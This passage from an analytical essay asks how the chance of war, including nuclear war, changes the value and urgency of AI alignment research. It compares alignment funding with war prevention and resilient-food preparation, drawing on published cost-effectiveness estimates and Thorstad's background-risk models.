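| 1.20 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.08 |

If alignment research never does harm, the chance of war can reduce its importance by at most p. Even if every war made the work worthless, it would keep its full value if peace lasted, so M could not fall below 1 − p. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of war before advanced AI cannot use that chance to justify more than a 10% reduction. But if the research helped a victorious dictator stay in power, s or m could be negative and M could fall below 1 − p.

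M is above 1 when ds + cm is above 1. Since d and c together cannot exceed 1, this requires the work to be worth more in some wars than in peace. With the first funder's other figures, m would have to be above 1.64. War therefore has to raise the value of alignment work enough in the cases where AI arrives on time to make up for the cases where AI never arrives, or arrives when the research is out of date.

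Using a single p for all wars can hide large differences between them. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a conventional war in which today's work would keep 95% of its value, and a 3% chance of a full nuclear exchange in which it would keep 20%. The risk of conventional war lowers the work's expected value by 1.25% and the risk of nuclear war lowers it by 2.4%, so M is about 0.96. The nuclear war accounts for about two thirds of the loss, although it is only about one-eighth as likely as the conventional war.

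For the trustee in the opening example, the war has already begun, so p is 1, M is ds + cm, and the limit no longer helps. M would be 0.83 on the first funder's figures and 0.26 on the second's. Before the war, that disagreement would have changed M by at most a few per cent for somebody who thought peace very likely. Now it may determine the trustee's decision, so the trustee should spend some money on finding out how badly the fighting has damaged the chip factories.

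### Why little delay could still lower the value

The first funder's figure of 1.3 for m comes from Cotton-Barratt's formula, in which the value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total relevant work people do in time. If a war sent a quarter of alignment researchers into other jobs, an extra unit would be worth a third more, so m would be 1.33.

That gain depends on developers using the results. Staff on a secret government project might ignore outside research, or never see it because their superiors restrict what they read. If developers used three quarters as much outside research as in peacetime, m would fall from 1.33 back to 1, and if they used half as much, it would fall to 0.67.

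The war could also change what developers build. Methods for making a chatbot honest may not transfer well to a system that plans air strikes, and commanders may care more about whether a model obeys than why. Research that comes too late would still be worth nothing. People who think war would make alignment more pressing are right to stress the danger, but m is greater than 1 only if the research is also ready, relevant and available to the people who can use it.

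### The shift towards early dates

M measures importance, not timing. To decide when to fund work, a funder needs to know the chance that peace lasts until a given year. If the chance of war is 2% a year, the chance of ten years without war is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and the chance of thirty is about 55%.

Suppose a forecaster thinks advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in ten years or in thirty, and that any war before then would make today's alignment work worthless. If peace were certain, each date would account for half of the work's expected value. With a chance of war of about 2% a year, the early date's contribution falls from 50% of that original value to 41%, and the late date's falls to 27%. The early date then accounts for 60% of the remaining value. The chance of war acts like a discount rate, reducing value more the further off it lies.

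The forecaster should therefore lean towards work that would be useful soon. For a project that must start now to be ready in ten years, waiting would lose half of the value if peace were certain, but 60% of a smaller value with the hazard of war. This larger proportional loss is a reason to spend a fixed alignment budget earlier, but not to enlarge it. The absolute loss from waiting falls from 50 points to 41, so urgency falls too, though by less than importance does.

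War can also raise urgency outright while lowering importance. The plainest case is the crash programme in the opening section, which brings advanced AI forward. But it can happen even if nobody speeds up, because a war may interrupt the research itself. Suppose advanced AI is twenty years away and a funder could wait five years at no cost if peace were certain. At a hazard of 2%, there is nearly a 10% chance that a war begins during those five years. Suppose also that finished research keeps 83% of its value in a war, as it does for the first funder, but that a funder who has waited can then buy only half as much of it. The expected cost of waiting is

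0.096 × 0.83 × 0.5 = 0.04

or 4% of the work's peacetime value, where it used to be zero. Over the full twenty years, the possibility of war lowers the importance of the work by nearly 6%. The funder has slightly less reason to do the work and a new reason not to put it off.

### When a war favours patient work

The risk of war shifts weight towards early dates only if it continues for years. If there is a 40% chance of war within the next two years and almost none afterwards, peace is about as likely to last thirty years as ten. Dates ten and thirty years away then each keep about 60% of their weight, so their relative weight barely changes.

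It also depends on the work losing most of its value in a war. If every war causes a long delay, after which today's work keeps a fraction s of its value, the forecaster who gives equal chances to ten years and thirty still gives the early date 41 points. The later dates get 27 points from peace, plus s times the 32 points assigned to war. Late arrival then carries more weight than early arrival if s is above about 0.43. The first funder's figure of 0.4 is just below that threshold.

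If war is near and would close the chip factories for decades, the trustee therefore has a reason to favour foundational work, such as theory that does not depend on one design, clear textbooks, and training for people young enough to use it later. Such work has a higher s than a method built around the quirks of this year's models. The trustee might still hurry some experiments on current models if the government seemed likely to take those models away, but the results would have to be general enough to remain useful after the models were gone.

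### Comparing alignment with preventing war

Preventing a war improves the long-term future in proportion to the harm the war would do to it. Suppose the chance of a good outcome from AI is 60% if peace lasts and 50% if war breaks out. Cutting the chance of war by one percentage point then raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 percentage points. With the first funder's M, alignment work would match that gain if it raised the chance of a good outcome in peacetime by slightly more than 0.1 points. A funder who cares only about the long-term future can then compare the costs of the two.

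Most people also care about the victims of the war. If the war would kill 100 million people, lowering its probability by one percentage point saves a million lives in expectation, regardless of the effect on AI. Alignment work could also save people alive today, since misaligned AI could kill them.

The LessWrong commenter who in 2011 put the chance of nuclear war preventing a good singularity at between 0.1% and 1% had not broken the estimate down. Another participant pointed out that it is the product of three probabilities: that a nuclear war happens, that such a war rules out a good singularity which would otherwise have come, and that one would otherwise have come. The participant suggested 1/5 for the war and 1/4 for the good singularity. Together these make 1/20, so

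chance that a war forecloses a good singularity = 20 × (0.1% to 1%) = 2% to 20%

The participant thought the lower end of this range could well be right and the upper end might be.

In the model above, if p is 1/5 and a is between 2% and 20%, prevention alone would reduce the importance of alignment work by roughly 0.4% to 4%. The range for a may be too high, since the 2011 estimate also includes good outcomes lost to badly made AI.

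The two also disagreed about how much it matters that war might help. The participant who did the calculation thought there was a substantial chance that, once people counted effects in both directions, nuclear war would make a good singularity more likely. The commenter accepted this but thought it changed little. If the odds are two to one that war does harm, and the harm and the benefit are equally large, the expected harm is 2/3 − 1/3, or a third of what it would be if war were certain to do harm, which is still roughly the same order of magnitude. The reply is correct for those odds, but at even odds the expected harm is zero, and nobody in the discussion offered evidence to distinguish between the two.

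The commenter conceded that a particular measure to prevent nuclear war might increase existential risk even if preventing nuclear war reduced it on average, because the wars that the measure prevents may not be typical. We could learn little about the value of preventing a war between the United States and China from a programme that made a clash between India and Pakistan less likely. The commenter was so unsure that gathering more information seemed a better use of money than donating to groups that work on nuclear risk.

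Later opinion among people who rank such causes has mostly favoured AI. The forum commenter who stressed the indirect harm of nuclear war, including a permanent dictatorship built on AI, had still recommended spending less than 1% as much at the margin on preventing nuclear war as on AI, because AI seemed a larger and nearer danger that extra money could do more to reduce. The commenter thought an exceptionally effective way to make nuclear war less likely would be worth funding for the present lives it saved, and would also help future generations, but that such opportunities are extremely scarce.

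### Preparing to survive a war

Besides aligning AI or preventing a war, people could work on helping others survive one. The most detailed comparison of such work with AI safety is *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022). It weighs the long-term benefits of preparing to produce resilient foods against those of further work on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Resilient foods are ones that farmers and factories could produce with little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

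The comparison comes from a simulation that draws a value for each uncertain input from a range, calculates how much good a dollar does for each cause, and repeats this 32,000 times. One version uses a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and the other uses the judgement of Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper.

On the food side, both versions put the chance of a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia at roughly 0.5% a year. The survey version assumes that such a war would destroy 42% of the value of humanity's long-term future, and Sandberg assumes 7%. Spending about $100 million on research and planning would avoid 30% of that loss in the survey version and 20% in Sandberg's.

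To estimate the risk from AI, the paper multiplies a total existential risk of 16% over a century by AI's share, about a quarter, and combines the result with a direct estimate of 8%. It projects that about 500 safety researchers will be working by the time dangerous systems exist, and assumes that doubling their work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. Each new researcher costs $6 million over a career and brings others into the field.

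The table gives the probability that a dollar spent on resilient foods does more good than a dollar added to the $3 billion that, by the paper's estimate, AI safety would receive anyway.

| Dollar spent on resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next one | 98% | 99% |
| The 100 millionth | 84% | 93% |

These percentages describe how often food came out ahead in the simulation. They depend on the inputs, and Denkenberger and colleagues warn that the errors the simulation cannot measure are probably larger than those it can. Food has the advantage because it was neglected, not because it matters more than AI. People had spent under $1 million directly on preparing resilient foods for a catastrophe, so the cheapest and most useful steps remained. *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, a companion paper by Denkenberger,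 Sandberg and colleagues, concludes that AI safety is more important overall and should receive more money in total.

*The Unjournal*, a project that publishes open reviews of research, asked three specialists to evaluate the food paper. They gave it overall ratings of 40, 65 and 80 out of 100. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, was the harshest. He found it absurd on its face that $86 million could undo some 40% of the effects of a full-scale nuclear war, since someone would also have to spread the knowledge, supply the raw materials and keep distribution running afterwards. He objected to giving future costs and benefits the same weight as present ones. He also objected to using AI safety as the only comparison, because a mediocre case for food would look excellent beside a very poor case for AI.

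In their replies to the evaluations of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, Denkenberger and his co-authors conceded that they had since raised their cost estimate and that discounting deserved more work. They also said they had meant to attract new money to food, not to draw it away from AI. The survey has obvious weaknesses too, since only eight of 32 researchers answered and two of those eight had helped write the paper.

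An independent estimate is much less favourable to food. *Speedrun: Demonstrate the ability to rapidly scale food production* estimates that cutting existential risk by 0.01 percentage points through pilot projects would cost about $260 million, with a likely range from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The central figure works out to $2.6 million for each one-in-a-million reduction. For the same reduction through AI safety, the middle of the range given by Denkenberger and colleagues is a little over $2 million. On those figures the two causes are about equally cost-effective, though *Speedrun* calls its estimate extremely rough.

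The paper's most important simplification here is that it treats war and AI as unrelated. Another evaluator, the applied probabilist Anca Hanea, asked whether the two halves of the model were independent. They are not, as the paper acknowledges. The model leaves out, for example, the possibility that a nuclear war causes a collapse that stops anyone from ever building advanced AI. In their reply, the authors listed other connections, including AI in nuclear command systems and the number of chip factories that a war would destroy.

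We can use the formula for M to roughly estimate the missing effect. If the 100 millionth dollar spent on food is six times as effective as a dollar spent on AI safety in the survey version of the paper's model, multiplying the value of AI safety by 0.97 raises the ratio to 6.2, and multiplying it by 0.70 raises the ratio to 8.6. Neither change is large compared with the model's other uncertainties.

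The case for preparing food is more sensitive to AI forecasts than the case for alignment is to forecasts of war. According to the paper, advanced AI would cut short the usefulness of food preparations, either by destroying humanity or by providing far better technology. The preparations last about 20 years on average in the survey version and 75 in Sandberg's. If advanced AI arrived in ten years, the advantage of the 100 millionth dollar spent on food would shrink by roughly half in the survey version and disappear in Sandberg's.

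Preparing to feed people after a nuclear war is urgent for a different reason from alignment work. A nuclear war could start at any time, and companies that already turn gas or plant fibre into food have much of the expertise. The paper therefore recommends spending most of the $100 million within a few years, then a smaller amount to keep the plans up to date. It gives arguments both for funding AI safety now and for funding it later.

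Preparing for a nuclear war by developing resilient foods would also make alignment work more important. If more people and institutions survived, the survivors would be more likely to resume AI development, so a would fall. They would also be better able to preserve and use what earlier researchers had learned, so s would rise. One possible drawback of resilient foods is that governments that expected to feed their people might keep larger arsenals, and the survey version subtracts 4% from the benefit to account for this.

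### Other dangers in the background

The comparison so far counts only wars that come before advanced AI. A later war or an engineered pandemic could still destroy what successful alignment had saved. Thorstad argues that this should lower the value people place on reducing any single existential risk.

His simplest model, in *High risk, low reward*, gives every century of human history the same value and the same risk of extinction, r. Anyone who prevents extinction this century gains this century and all the later ones that humanity can expect to survive. In centuries, the gain is

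1/r

If the existential risk is 20% a century, humanity's expected future is five centuries. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth a hundredth of that, or five years of human history. If the risk is 0.2% a century, the same cut is worth five hundred years. In this model, a higher total risk makes each percentage point of reduction less valuable, because the people saved will probably soon die of something else. Yet people often cite a high total risk as a reason to work on existential threats.

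Suppose the total risk is 20% in every century, with ten percentage points from AI and ten from war and other dangers. Permanently removing war and the other dangers would halve the total, which would double the value of each point that alignment takes off the risk from AI. Success in either peace or alignment therefore makes the other more valuable.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) shows how large the effect can be. He starts from a published estimate which, using the most favourable of its three methods, found that spending $250 billion to cut the risk from biological threats by 1% would save a year of human life for between 12.5 cents and $5. Adding a total existential risk of 20% a century raises the cost to between $50 and $200. If the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. By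 comparison, good global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

The argument has an important exception, which Thorstad discusses at length. Humanity may be in a *time of perils*, in which risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive. If risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century gains about a thousand centuries instead of five, so each percentage point is worth 200 times as much. Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far, but people who hope that aligned AI would end the danger of nuclear war are in effect predicting that it will.

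Critics also question his high estimates of long-run risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's suggestion that this is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds both equally credible should average the expected lifespans they imply rather than the risks themselves. At 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, and at 0.01% about 10,000. The average is 5,500 years, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.018% a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. Uncertainty about the background risk therefore raises the value of alignment, because futures in which humanity is fairly safe contribute most of the expected benefit.

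Thorstad's argument makes little difference to the choice between alignment work and preventing war, because it lowers the long-term value of both. It matters when the alternative is helping people now, for example by preventing malaria. It also gives a funder who accepts it more reason to count the lives that a war would take in the present.

### Choosing projects

Most funders choose between projects rather than whole causes, and a war would affect some alignment projects much more than others. The values below are invented and scaled so that experiments on the largest current models are worth 1 in peacetime. The last two columns use the chances of war and delay from the two cases at the start of this section.

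| Project | Peace | Little delay | Long delay | Average when p = 20% | Average when p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on the largest current models | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Safety methods that a hurried developer could apply in weeks | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Theory, textbooks and training in several countries | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

When war is fairly unlikely, the three projects are so close in value that the choice should depend on the skill of the people running them. When war is likely and would probably cause a long delay, theory and training are clearly better because they avoid very bad results, even though they are never the best choice if there is peace or the delay is short.

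Some changes would help almost any project keep its value during a war. Researchers can test a method on small open models as well as on a company's largest one, so that others could continue the work without access to the company. They can write down the practical details that colleagues usually pass on in person. Groups can keep staff and copies of their work in more than one country. A foundation can hold part of its money where a war would not freeze it. These precautions are cheap, and some are useful in peacetime too, because companies fail and staff leave for other reasons.

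Other projects might both make a war less likely and make AI safer. Better ways to check what a data centre is doing would help governments trust an agreement to slow AI development, and could calm fears that a rival was close to a breakthrough. Protecting models from theft would preserve a careful developer's lead. Researchers who study how AI systems fail under pressure could show military officials why such systems should not control nuclear weapons, and regular meetings between Chinese and American scientists would give each side someone to call in a crisis.

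A project with two aims is not automatically better than one with a single aim. According to the post in the debate about nuclear extinction risk, it would be suspicious if the best ways to limit a nuclear war's direct damage were also the best ways to limit its indirect effects, and the same caution applies here. Suppose a verification project cuts the chance of war by 0.1 percentage points and, separately, raises the chance of a good outcome from AI by 0.05 points. If war would lower the chance of a good outcome by ten points, making war less likely adds 0.01 points, for a total of 0.06. A pure alignment project that adds 0.08 points in peacetime is still better for the long-term future at either funder's M, though in the gloomier case this holds only if the verification project's 0.05-point benefit also shrinks in wartime. The verification project could still be the better choice overall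 once the funder counts the lives that peace would save.
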